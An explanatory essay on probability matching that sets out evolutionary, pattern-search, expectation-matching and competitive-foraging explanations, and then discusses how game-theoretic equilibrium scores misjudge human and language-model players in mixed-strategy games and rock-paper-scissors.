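But replenishment does not justify probability matching in the light game, because guessing green does not make green any less likely on the next trial. People might bring to the game a habit of checking neglected options from environments where rewards run out. Guo and Hermundstad's mathematics does not show that they do, and such a habit would still lose money there.

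### When everyone has the same luck

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, describes an environment in which natural selection favours exact probability matching. Animals live for one generation and nest in a valley or on a plateau. The weather is sunny in 75% of generations and rainy in the rest. In sunny weather, animals in the valley have three offspring each and animals on the plateau have none. In rainy weather the valley floods, and the numbers are reversed.

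An animal averages 2.25 offspring in the valley and 0.75 on the plateau. But a population that always nests in the valley dies out at the first flood, like the earlier population that always made the risky choice.

Suppose instead that each animal inherits a probability *f* of nesting in the valley. A large population multiplies by 3*f* in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − *f*) in a rainy one. Over many generations, about 75% of these multiplications are by the first number and 25% by the second, so the average logarithm of growth per generation is

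log 3 + 0.75 log *f* + 0.25 log(1 − *f*).

The first term does not depend on *f*. To find the best value, set the derivative of the rest to zero:

0.75/*f* − 0.25/(1 − *f*) = 0.

This gives 0.75(1 − *f*) = 0.25*f*, so *f* = 0.75. The function curves downward everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is its maximum. A lineage grows fastest when its animals nest in the valley with probability 0.75, the same as the probability of sun.

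| Chance of nesting in the valley | Average offspring per animal | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | × 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.88 | × 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.10 | × 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.25 | Extinct after the first rainy generation |

In Brennan and Lo's simulation, two populations started with ten animals each. The population that always chose the valley grew to nearly 16 million in 13 generations, then died out when it rained. The population that chose the valley 75% of the time reached about 174 million by generation 25.

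In this environment, every nest gets the same weather and growth multiplies across generations, so a growth factor of zero in one generation wipes out all earlier growth. If each nest had its own weather, a large population that always chose the valley would grow by a factor of about 2.25 per generation, and natural selection would favour that choice.

The light game has neither feature. One person's wrong guess does not ruin anyone else, and it costs the player only one payment, not their earlier winnings. Total winnings are the sum of the payments, so the player should make as many correct guesses as possible. The best strategy would be different if players had to stake all their winnings on every trial and could divide the stake between the colours. Putting everything on green would then leave them with nothing the first time red came up.

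Natural selection could still have left people with a tendency to mix their choices, which they carry into games where it doesn't help. *To maximize or randomize* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) tested this with a game in which participants guessed which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One picture came up 70% of the time. Some participants earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Others earned two for a correct guess and one for a wrong one. If these payments were numbers of offspring and the same picture came up for everyone, the fastest-growing lineage would choose the likelier picture 70% of the time under the first scheme and always under the second.

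Among the 75 participants whose results counted, those who got nothing for a wrong guess did mix their choices more, even though they had more to gain by maximizing. A correct guess earned them two dollars more than a wrong one, compared with one dollar in the other group. But participants' behavior did not exactly match the model's predictions of 70% in one group and 100% in the other.

The experiment also does not show that shared risk in the past caused the difference. Getting nothing for a wrong guess may instead have made people try harder to predict every picture. The difference between the groups appeared only among participants who said they had used a strategy. About 44% said they had found a pattern, although there was none, and these people mixed their choices more than others. These results fit pattern search at least as well as the evolutionary explanation.

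### Matching when there is nothing to find

If people match only because they are looking for a pattern, they should stop when a pattern could not help them. Koehler and James tested this with a bag of green and red marbles. Some students watched 40 random draws, 30 of them green, one at a time. Others only heard the totals. The students then guessed the colours of 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Some guessed one by one, while others stated only how many times they would guess each colour.

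Students who heard and gave only totals could not see a pattern or use one. Yet Koehler and James found no sign that matching was less common in these conditions. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and 14 always chose green. In a repeat of the study with imaginary payments, exact matching was most common among the students who heard and gave only totals.

Koehler and James explain this by what they call *expectation matching*. Someone who hears that a die has seven green faces and three red ones quickly comes to expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. That is a good estimate of what will happen, but people also use it to decide what to guess. The strategy of always guessing green takes more thought to come up with.

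If so, people should recognize the better strategy when someone describes it. In the game with coins under cups, Koehler and James described both strategies after participants had guessed but before they saw the coins. Most participants said that always choosing the likelier colour would earn more, including over 40% of those who had matched. The results were less clear in the marble study, where 50 students ranked maximizing higher and 52 ranked matching higher. Still, far more students ranked maximizing higher than had used it.

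In a second cup experiment, some participants compared the strategies before they played. About 53% of them then chose the more likely colour every time, compared with 35% of the participants who did not do this. The comparison gave them no new information about the coins, so their earlier beliefs about the environment cannot explain the difference. But of the participants who said after the game that maximizing would earn more, about three in ten had not maximized. Some may have had a goal other than earning the most money, or thought the strategy was too simple to be right.

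Scores on the cognitive reflection test support the same conclusion. The test has three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. In the marble study, matchers scored lower than maximizers. In the first cup experiment, 17 of the 23 people who solved all three problems always chose the likelier colour, compared with 2 of the 18 who solved none.

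This is strong evidence that matching in these games is usually a mistake by the players' own standards. They knew the odds and that the draws were random, and many preferred the other strategy after thinking about it.

The link with ability is less consistent when people have to learn the odds from a sequence of outcomes. Lo and colleagues found that people who had taken classes in probability or statistics mixed their choices more. Koehler and James mention studies in which people with better working memory were less likely to maximize. More capable people may look harder for a pattern in these games, or find it easier to keep track of a complicated strategy.

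### People and baboons

If people match because they are looking for patterns, they should match less when patterns are harder to find. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) tested this with people and Guinea baboons. Both chose among shapes on a screen, one of which earned a reward on 70% of trials. When there were two shapes, the other earned a reward on the remaining 30%, and when there were three, the other two each did so on 15%.

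In the longer version of the human experiment, 13 of 39 people were maximizing by the end of the two-shape game, and 26 of 39 by the end of the three-shape game. A third shape adds many more patterns to consider. For example, the last two outcomes can occur in nine combinations instead of four.

Matching also scores lower with three shapes than with two (53.5% instead of 58%), while maximizing still scores 70%, so people may have had more reason to stop matching. But in another version, participants who guessed wrong could see and select the correct shape and still collect the full reward. Matching then cost them no money in either game, and they were still more likely to maximize with three shapes. This favours pattern search over a simple response to the payments as the explanation.

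When a wrong choice cost them food, all of the baboons came to maximize in both games. When they could correct a wrong choice and still get the food, most of them kept choosing the same place on the screen. They evidently maximized only when they gained by it. Maximizing does not seem to require much intelligence.

The baboons' behavior counts against the view that all primates inherited matching. Saldana and colleagues also point out that shared risk alone does not explain why young children often maximize more than adults, or why adults maximize more when there are three options. The evidence from other animals is mixed. Saldana and colleagues list fish and pigeons among the species that match, whereas Feher da Silva and Baldo list both among those that tend to maximize.

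These results also make it less likely that expectation matching is the whole explanation, because people can expect a shape to pay off on 70% of trials whether there are one or two other shapes. But pattern search cannot explain why students who saw only totals still matched. People probably match for different reasons in different tasks.

### Which explanation fits which experiment

Pattern search is a good partial explanation for probability matching when people see outcomes one at a time and don't know what produces them, as in the light game and the tasks with the ball, the film stars and the shapes. Players would still have earned more in the random versions by always choosing the likelier option. But concluding that they are bad at prediction would go too far, because the same search can help when there is a pattern. How often it helps outside the laboratory is unknown, and the one-in-four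 threshold assumes that people always find the pattern if there is one.

Expectation matching is the better explanation when people know the odds and know that the draws are random, as they did with the cups and the marbles. The normative model describes those tests correctly, so matching was a mistake. It would be a mistake even if patterns were common in some other environment, because the experimenters had told these players how they placed the coins and drew the marbles.

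Replenishment explains why animals divide their visits between options that refill, and on some schedules their choices are not mistakes. When individuals share the same risks, natural selection can favour exact matching under some conditions, but there is little evidence that it produced the matching seen in any of these experiments. Even if it did, people who were paid separately for each correct guess would still have earned more by maximizing.

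## When others compete for the same reward

In most of the guessing games so far, a correct guess paid the same no matter how many people made it. But sometimes players have to share the reward, as in the version of the light game where everyone who guesses right splits a dollar. Each extra player who guesses green then lowers what the others can expect to earn by guessing green, so red can become the better guess.

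Ecologists study this problem in animals that spread out over patches of food. In 1969, Fretwell and Lucas described an *ideal free distribution*, in which no forager can gain by moving to another site. "Ideal" means the foragers know how good each site is, and "free" means nothing stops them from moving.

Suppose that ten foragers choose between a rich site with 70 units of food and a poor one with 30. The foragers at each site share its food equally:

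| Foragers at rich and poor site | Units each at the rich site | Units each at the poor site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 7.8 | 30 |
| 8 and 2 | 8.75 | 15 |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 4 | 11.7 | 7.5 |

If all ten foragers go to the rich site, each gets 7 units, while one who moves to the poor site alone gets 30. Others then have a reason to follow, until seven are at the rich site and three at the poor one. At that point each forager gets 10 units. One who moved from the rich site to the poor one would get 7.5, and one who moved the other way would get 8.75. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by moving.

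Any one of the three foragers at the 30-unit site would have got less by switching to the 70-unit site. An evaluator who knew only the size of each site might call their choice foolish, but that would misdescribe the test because it ignores this loss.

The foragers as a group are matching, since 70% of them are at the site with 70% of the food. But if the same seven always go to the rich site and the same three to the poor one, no individual is matching. The ideal free distribution can therefore explain why a group spreads out in proportion to the food, but not why one animal or person would keep switching between sites.

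### When every forager randomizes

Foragers who cannot agree on who goes where may choose at random. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, analyse games in which all players pick a site at the same time. Many equilibria give the players fixed roles, but the players would have to coordinate to settle on one. If extra visitors never raise the reward a player gets at a site, there is only one equilibrium in which all players choose among the sites with the same probabilities.

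To find it for the two sites above, let each of *k* foragers choose the rich site with probability *p*. At least one of them goes there with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the visitors collect 70 times that amount between them on average. The average number of visitors is *kp*, which makes a visit to the rich site worth

70 × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] / (*kp*).

By the same reasoning, a visit to the poor site is worth

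30 × (1 − *p*ᵏ) / [*k*(1 − *p*)].

With two foragers, these simplify to 35(2 − *p*) and 15(1 + *p*). The first is at least 35 and the second at most 30, so both foragers should always choose the rich site, and one rival is not enough to justify any matching.

With three foragers, the two values are equal when 2*p*² − 12*p* + 9 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.88. Saldana and colleagues call a rate like this, between matching and maximizing, *over-matching*.

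The table shows how the equilibrium changes with the size of the group. It also shows what a visit to each site is worth when all the other foragers match by choosing the rich site 70% of the time:

| Foragers | Rich site, if the others match | Poor site, if the others match | Equilibrium chance of choosing the rich site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5 | 25.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 32.4 | 21.9 | 88% |
| 5 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 76% |
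| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 71% |

In a group of *k* matchers, the rich site is always better, but its advantage shrinks as the group grows. When *p* is 0.7, a visit to the rich site is worth (100/*k*)(1 − 0.3ᵏ) and a visit to the poor site is worth (100/*k*)(1 − 0.7ᵏ). The terms 0.3ᵏ and 0.7ᵏ are the chances that nobody visits the rich site and the poor site, respectively, and any food there goes to waste. Both become tiny in a large group, so matching is almost an equilibrium for ten foragers but far from an equilibrium for three.

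Even then, an individual does not have to match. At the equilibrium for ten foragers, both sites are worth the same, so a forager who always went to one site would do as well as one who randomized. Collet and Korman note that a population of specialists in the right proportions is equivalent to one in which everyone randomizes, if individuals meet at random.

The result also depends on what happens when foragers meet. Collet and Korman mainly study a harsher rule, under which a forager gets the food only if nobody else comes to the same site. With two foragers, a visit to the rich site is then worth 70(1 − *p*) and a visit to the poor one 30*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.7, so a single rival is now enough to make matching an equilibrium. With ten foragers under this rule, the equilibrium chance of choosing the rich site is only 52%. An evaluator therefore has to know both how many rivals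 there are and what each gets when they choose the same site before deciding whether competition justifies matching.

Competition can also affect what people should expect from unfamiliar gambles. Suppose the food at each site comes in one piece, which goes to a random visitor. With seven foragers at the rich site and three at the poor one, each forager has a one-in-seven chance of 70 units at the rich site or a one-in-three chance of 30 at the poor one. Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues (2021), in *The ecology of competition*, argue that competition commonly links high payoffs to low probabilities in this way. Someone who assumes that a large prize is hard to win may therefore be relying on a real pattern. The assumption would mislead them in an experiment where the researcher set payoffs and probabilities independently.

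### How well groups of people spread out

Real groups only roughly follow the ideal free distribution. In Goldstone and Ashpole's *The Distribution of People to Resources in a Networked Multi-player Environment*, many people searched for food at once in a shared virtual world. The experimenters split the food between two pools 50/50, 65/35 or 80/20. Earlier work had found *undermatching*, in which too few people go to the richer pool. In *Sub-optimalities in group foraging and resource competition*, Roberts and Goldstone (2009) tried three pools, pools of different sizes and a penalty for travelling between pools, and found undermatching in every condition.

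Suppose 20 people share 100 units of food split between two pools. The richer pool holds 80 units, but only 14 people go there. They get 5.7 units each, while the six at the poorer pool get 3.3 each. If one of the six moved, that person would get 5.3. Even allowing for competition, the six are making a mistake unless the move itself would use up at least two units or they cannot tell which pool is richer.

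### A rival who copies

People can adjust well to a rival if they have enough practice. In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) had participants choose repeatedly between two options while competing against a computer. Probability matching earned the most when the computer tended to imitate the participant's choices, and maximizing earned the most when it ignored them. By the end, participants were accurately using the better strategy in both conditions, whether or not they had been told the odds.

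It may seem odd that matching could be the best strategy against one rival, since two foragers who share food should both always choose the rich site. The difference is that an imitator's choices depend on the participant's. In a simplified version of the task, a player and an imitator choose between sites with 70 and 30 units and split the food if they meet. If the player visits the rich site with probability *p*, so does the imitator, but they choose independently in each round. The player's average gain is

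70*p*(1 − *p*/2) + 30(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − *p*)/2].

The derivative of this is 70 − 100*p*, so the gain is highest at *p* = 0.7. The player then averages 39.5 units per round, compared with 35 for always choosing the rich site. The player has to mix in this game because the imitator would soon choose the same site as a specialist in every round.

A player who only compared the average payoffs of the two sites would not discover this. At *p* = 0.7, a visit to the rich site yields 45.5 units on average and a visit to the poor site yields 25.5, so this player would visit the rich site more and more often and end up with 35 units per round. To do better, a player has to consider how the rival reacts.

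Schulze and colleagues' comparison of learning models supports this explanation. Only models that represented the opponent's behaviour accounted for the difference between the two conditions, and the best of these assumed that people learn to avoid their competitor.

So people can learn to match when a rival makes it worthwhile. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that people match in the light game because they are used to competition. Participants whose opponent ignored them learned to maximize, so they could drop any habit of matching they brought with them.

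### Deciding before a rival does

Rivals also affect how long an agent should think. If we criticise someone for choosing a flat on too little evidence after one short visit, we are assuming that the flat will still be available after a second.

Suppose that two agents both want the better of two items. A quick look identifies the better one 70% of the time, and a longer look 80% of the time. Let *r* be the chance that the rival chooses after a quick look while the agent is still looking. The rival then takes the better item 70% of the time, leaving it for the agent only 30% of the time. The agent's chance of getting the better item by taking a longer look is

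0.3*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*) = 0.8 − 0.5*r*.

This is above 70% only if *r* is below 0.2. The agent should therefore choose immediately if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the rival will take the reward first.

Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, used simulated evolution to study this trade-off. Their agents knew the average payoff of one urn and could learn about another only by drawing samples from it. The averages ranged from 1 to 4. After each sample, an agent could keep the urn it knew, take the other one or draw again. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their decision rules with occasional mutations.

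The simulations had three versions. Under *indirect competition*, each agent chose alone and competed with others only in the number of its offspring. Under *direct competition*, two agents sampled the same urn, and the game ended as soon as either of them decided. Under *extreme competition*, each agent sampled the other's urn and could take it in exchange for its own.

| Competition | Samples that agents evolved to take | Average payoff |
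|---|---|---|
| Indirect | The most, and more when the samples varied more | 3.12 |
| Direct | Fewer, and only moderately more when the samples varied more | 3.01 |
| Extreme | One, however much the samples varied | 2.49 |

The payoff under extreme competition is a poor measure of how well the agents chose. The two agents always end up with the same two urns between them, so any pair will average about 2.5 over many games, however well they choose. Choosing at random would also have earned 2.5, so matching that figure doesn't show that the agents gained nothing from their sample. The number of samples they took is better evidence that competition made them hasty.

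Hintze and colleagues describe extreme competition as devastating for the evolution of careful decisions, but they also say the agents evolved the best strategies for the environment they faced. Hintze told PsyPost that quick decisions in the face of competition are "not irrational" (*Scientists examine how competition influences the evolution of decision making*).

People also search less when they have rivals. *Rivals in the dark* (2014) found that people with competitors sampled uncertain options far less than people who were alone. In its simulations, an agent did best with a very short search if it expected its competitors to choose quickly or did not know how long they would take. Tiokhin and Derex (2019) found a similar effect in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. This was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before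 the researchers collected the data.

An evaluator who criticizes players for gathering too little evidence, but ignores their real rivals, has misdescribed the test. The criticism is fair when someone is alone, more samples would take almost no time or effort, and the options will not disappear. Even then, calling that person a bad decision-maker in general would go too far, because they may have learned to hurry in competitive surroundings. But people sample much more when they are alone, so they evidently do not treat every choice as a race.

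Competition can lead to bad results even when nobody makes a mistake. If two agents both decide after a quick look because each expects the other to, neither could gain by being the only one to look longer. Yet in a market where careful buyers encourage sellers to improve their products, everyone might be better off if both agents took more time.

### Responding to rivals or only seeming to

Hasty or mixed choices are weak evidence that an agent was allowing for competitors, although someone defending those choices could always say it was. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, probability matching evolves because all the animals in one place have the same weather, even though no rivals divide the food. People may also match because they are looking for a pattern.

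Agents can also evolve to use little information when no rival could take anything from them. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) simulated agents that had to work out which of two sources was sending them a signal. They could receive up to 100 pieces of information, with no penalty for using more. When the sources were easy to tell apart, the agents evolved small networks that relied mostly on the last few pieces. When the task was harder, they evolved larger networks and used a longer history. A short search may therefore mean only that the problem was easy.

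A better test is to change only the rivals. If the other foragers play the equilibrium at the two sites described earlier, an agent that adjusts to competition should choose the rich site about 71% of the time in a group of ten, 88% in a group of three and always in a pair. An agent that chooses it 70% of the time in every group behaves as though it always had many rivals. In a pair whose other member always chose the rich site, this agent would average 33.5 units, instead of the 35 it would get by always choosing the rich site too.

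Experimenters can also change what people know about their rivals. Goldstone, Ashpole and Roberts (2005), in *Knowledge of resources and competitors in human foraging*, found that too many people went to the richer pool when they could see the food but not one another, and too few when they could see one another but not the food. This suggests that people avoided crowds when they could see them. But the conditions also differed in whether people could see the food, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of seeing rivals.

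The direction of the response matters too, because other animals can be a source of information. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2011), in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*, modelled sticklebacks choosing between two identical refuges after some fish or replicas had gone to one side. In the model, each fish treats the others' choices as evidence about which refuge is better, then chooses each refuge with the probability that it is the better one. If a fish assumes that others are twice as likely to choose the better refuge as the worse one, a lead of two fish on the left makes the odds four to one in favour of the left, so it goes left 80% of the time. The model fitted the experiments well, including the fish's tendency to end up together. These fish match probabilities and respond to one another, but they move towards the crowd, whereas a forager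 avoiding competition would move away.

People may do both at different times. Roberts and Goldstone (2006), in *EPICURE*, simulated foragers that choose their moves by combining what they can see with a record of past rewards. The model reproduced the results of several of the experiments with virtual food, and its results suggested that people first use the sight of others to find the food. It also shows that a group can spread out much as people do without any member working out an equilibrium.

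An agent may adjust to rivals without knowing they exist. If more foragers arrive at the rich site, each visit brings less food, and an agent that tracks only its own rewards will start to go elsewhere. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a game to separate this kind of learning from learning based on beliefs about the opponent. Schulze and colleagues' imitating computer can also help to separate them, at least in the simplified version above, where comparing average payoffs leads a player to the wrong strategy.

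Another way to separate them would be to tell an agent before its first choice that nine others are already at the rich site and will stay there. An agent that understands what this means should go to the poor site immediately. One that learns only from its own rewards would have no reason to go there until it had tried the rich site and received a tenth of the food.

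## Opponents who do not play the equilibrium

Researchers who use games to test strategic reasoning often score players by how far their choices are from a Nash equilibrium. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, for example, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) picked two games partly because each has a known equilibrium that can serve as the standard of rational play. This standard assumes that the other players also follow the equilibrium, but many people and programs do not.

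In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, a player who does this will win, lose and tie equally often, while a player who always chooses paper will win every round. Always choosing paper is then the best response, but it stops working as soon as the opponent notices and switches to scissors. An evaluator could therefore be asking any of three questions about a player:

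- Does it *play the equilibrium*?
- Does it *best-respond* to what the others actually do?
- Is it *hard to exploit*, so that an opponent who learns how it chooses can earn little more than at equilibrium?

In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can exploit a player who randomizes equally, but that player doesn't benefit from opponents' habits. Always choosing paper also breaks even on average against an opponent who randomizes equally, and it loses on average only to opponents who play scissors more often than rock, whether by chance or because they predicted paper.

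### One large prize

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied a game in which the equilibrium and the best response can be far apart. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave a version of it to six language models. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to differ. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, in dollars:

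| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 100*k*, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

The experimenter can make one of Row's prizes larger by raising *k*. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row can expect

- 100*kq* + 100(1 − *q*) from Top
- 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*) from Bottom.

The difference is 100(*kq* − 1), so Row should play Top whenever *q* is greater than 1/*k*. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column expects 200 − 100*p* from Left and 100 + 100*p* from Right, which are equal when *p* is one half. At equilibrium, Row therefore plays Top half the time and Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*.

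Raising Row's prize for Top does not change how often Row should play Top at equilibrium. Row's mix has to leave Column with no reason to prefer Left or Right, and Column's prizes have not changed. Column has to adjust instead, by playing Left less often.

Goeree and Holt report that people's choices fit the equilibrium well when *k* was 2, but when it was 8, 96% of those in Row's position chose Top. Foster's models made a single choice in each conversation, against "another participant" and for imaginary money. They behaved in the same way as people, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at *k* = 8 when they reasoned before answering. An evaluator who measured the distance from 50% would give all these players close to the worst possible score.

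But at *k* = 8, Top is the better choice against anyone who plays Left more than 12.5% of the time. The table shows how often different Column players did so, and what each choice would earn Row on average against them:

| Column player | Played Left | Row's earnings from Top | Row's earnings from Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 46.9% | $428 | $153 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.1% | $262 | $177 |
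| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.7% | $217 | $183 |
| Goeree and Holt's participants | 16% | $212 | $184 |
| Gemma 4 | 14.7% | $203 | $185 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.6% | $111 | $198 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | $100 | $200 |

Against Luna, a Row player who always chose Top would average $262, while one who followed the equilibrium would average $219. If the other participant played like Luna, calling Top irrational would misdescribe the test. The same is true of the people in Goeree and Holt's experiment, although a slightly different group of Column players could easily have made Bottom the better choice.

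But Top is a mistake against Qwen3.8 or Gemini, and both models chose it about 99% of the time as Row. Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning to see why. In eight of ten replies as Row, Gemini chose Top because it predicted that Column would play Left often enough. In all ten replies as Column, it predicted that the large prize would tempt Row, and so chose Right. Gemini's choice as Row was therefore a bad response to its own choice as Column. In five of six replies as Row, Qwen3.8 treated Left and Right as equally likely.

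The Column players who chose Left also seem to have made a mistake, if their goal was to maximize their own earnings. Against opponents who play Top at least 95% of the time, Left earns them $105 or less and Right earns them $195 or more. In some replies, Haiku and Gemma 4 chose Left because it would give the two players more in total. If Row plays Top, the players together earn $900 from Left and $300 from Right. Foster's instructions described the earnings without telling the models to maximize their own, so an evaluator who calls these choices irrational is assuming a goal that the test did not state.

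### What a predictable player gives away

If Column knows that Row always plays Top, Column can choose Right every time and earn $200 instead of the equilibrium average of $150. Row then earns $100 instead of $187.50.

No opponent could learn a model's habits during Foster's game, because each decision was a one-off. But copies of the same model tend to choose alike. When two copies received the same prompt in Row's role at *k* = 8, they agreed 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% at equilibrium. Someone who has played against a few copies can therefore predict what the next one will do. Foster argues that learning a model's habits becomes more valuable as more people delegate decisions to it. A choice that is harmless in a single test can do harm in a target environment with many copies.

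To estimate the damage, Foster divided the replies to each prompt into two halves, found the opponent's best action against one half, and calculated what it earned against the other. Foster also ran the game with a tool that gave the models a random number between 0 and 1 if they asked for one. In the table, the opponent's gain is a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of *k*:

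| Model | Used the tool as Row, *k* = 8 | Chose Top with the tool available, *k* = 8 | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

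With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions at *k* = 2 but hardly ever when Row's prize for Top was larger. Nemotron usually requested one but often used the wrong probabilities. As Column at *k* = 8, it still played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

With the tool, the models could accurately follow a mix they were given. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster asked them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Without the tool, they nearly always gave the likelier letter, as Yang and Zhang had found with earlier models. With it, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Showing the models their own past choices helped much less. When shown them in a task that called for equal chances, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive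 decisions. This brought their totals close to half and half, but anyone who had seen the last choice could guess the next.

In the game itself, several models worked out the equilibrium mix but did not use it. All 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read and all 12 from Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action. So did 17 of 20 Haiku replies in Column's role. Many of the replies that chose Right pointed out that Right had the larger share in the equilibrium mix. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

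The model had to pick one action, and either earns the same against an equilibrium opponent. But breaking the tie by a rule that every copy shares is a mistake if opponents can learn the rule.

Counting choices can also make a predictable player appear to play the equilibrium. At *k* = 2, where the equilibrium is half and half for both players, all six models in Row's role chose whichever action came first in the prompt at least 96% of the time. Foster had put each action first in half of the prompts, so every model ended up choosing Top on about 50% of trials. An evaluator who looked only at that total would see no departure from equilibrium, yet an opponent who saw the prompt could predict almost every choice. Nemotron's 46.9% as Column has the same explanation, since it chose the first action 95.5% of the time in that role. A Row player who knew the order should therefore play Top when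 Left came first and Bottom when Right did.

Being hard to exploit does not always protect a player's earnings. At *k* = 8, a Row player who follows the equilibrium holds Column to $150 whatever Column does, but earns only $150 if Column always plays Right. To guarantee an average of $187.50, Row would have to play Top one time in eight, and Column could then earn more than $150 by playing Left. The same strategy achieves both aims only in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors.

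### Two programs with habits

Zheng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Rock beats scissors by four points to none, the other two wins are worth three points to one, and a tie gives each player two. The equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. On average, this mix earns

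- ¼ × 2 + ½ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2 against rock
- ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2 against paper
- ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2 against scissors.

The two players always share four points, so the opponent also averages two. Anyone who draws each move independently from this mix breaks even on average against every opponent, including one with an obvious habit.

The models played against two programs with obvious habits. Each program followed its rules 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other two moves. After a tie, it chose at random.

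| Program | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | Repeats its move | Switches to the move that beats its last one |
| Lose-stay | Switches to the move that its last one beats | Repeats its move |

Zheng and colleagues compared the models with people who had faced the same programs. The figures are average leads over the program, in points:

| Player | Against win-stay | Against lose-stay |
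|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix (calculated) | 0 | 0 |
| People | +6.30 | +24.72 |
| Models | +14.56 | −15.56 |

People could not have expected to gain 24.72 points by playing the equilibrium. They had to depart from it, and an evaluator who scored them by their distance from it would have marked them down for doing so. They succeeded partly by repeating winning moves, which they did over 20 percentage points more often against the lose-stay program. If that program has just lost with rock, it will probably play rock again, so paper will probably win again.

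The models also departed from the equilibrium, but in a way that helped them against only one of the programs. After losing, many of them tended to switch to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that lost with scissors against rock would switch to paper. Paper would probably beat the win-stay program, which tends to repeat rock after winning with it, but lose to the lose-stay program, which tends to switch to scissors. If both kept to their habits, the model would next lose with rock against paper, then with scissors against rock, and so on. Zheng and colleagues found that the models hardly changed this habit from one program to the other.

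Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the loss, which is an average over 18 matches of 50 rounds. Over that many matches, luck would give an equilibrium player's average a standard deviation of at most about four points. But DeepSeek-R1 lost by an average of 52.67 points, and without it the average loss would be only about eight. Claude 3.7 was the only model to come out ahead, by 13.33 points, which an equilibrium player could easily do by luck in three matches. The result is therefore better evidence about some of these models than about all six.

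Both people and models chose the three moves about equally often when they were not playing against these programs. In this version of the game, an opponent could exploit that by always playing rock, for an average lead of two-thirds of a point per round. However, the models' instructions ranked a win above a tie and a tie above a loss without giving the exact payoffs. A model had to discover those by playing, so it could not have calculated the equilibrium at the start.

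### When there may be another round

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Zheng and colleagues used, each player earns 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the other player 10. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. An evaluator can therefore call cooperating a mistake for anyone who wants only points, without knowing anything about the opponent.

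This changes if there may be more rounds. Suppose a partner cooperates until the other player defects, and defects forever after that. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the player's expected total is

- 65/(1 − δ) from always cooperating
- 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ) from always defecting.

Cooperating earns more than defecting when δ, the chance of another round, is above 35/65, or about 54%. At 75%, cooperating earns 260 points and defecting earns 205. At 50%, cooperating earns 130 and defecting earns 135.

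If both players know how many rounds there will be, the usual equilibrium argument works backwards from the last round. Both should defect in that round because no rounds follow it. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains them nothing, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the start. But against the partner just described, a player who defected in all four rounds would earn 205 points, while one who cooperated for three rounds and then defected would earn 295.

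Zheng and colleagues compared the models' cooperation with figures from an earlier experiment with people:

| Rounds | People cooperated | Models cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Exactly two | 10.1% | 21.4% |
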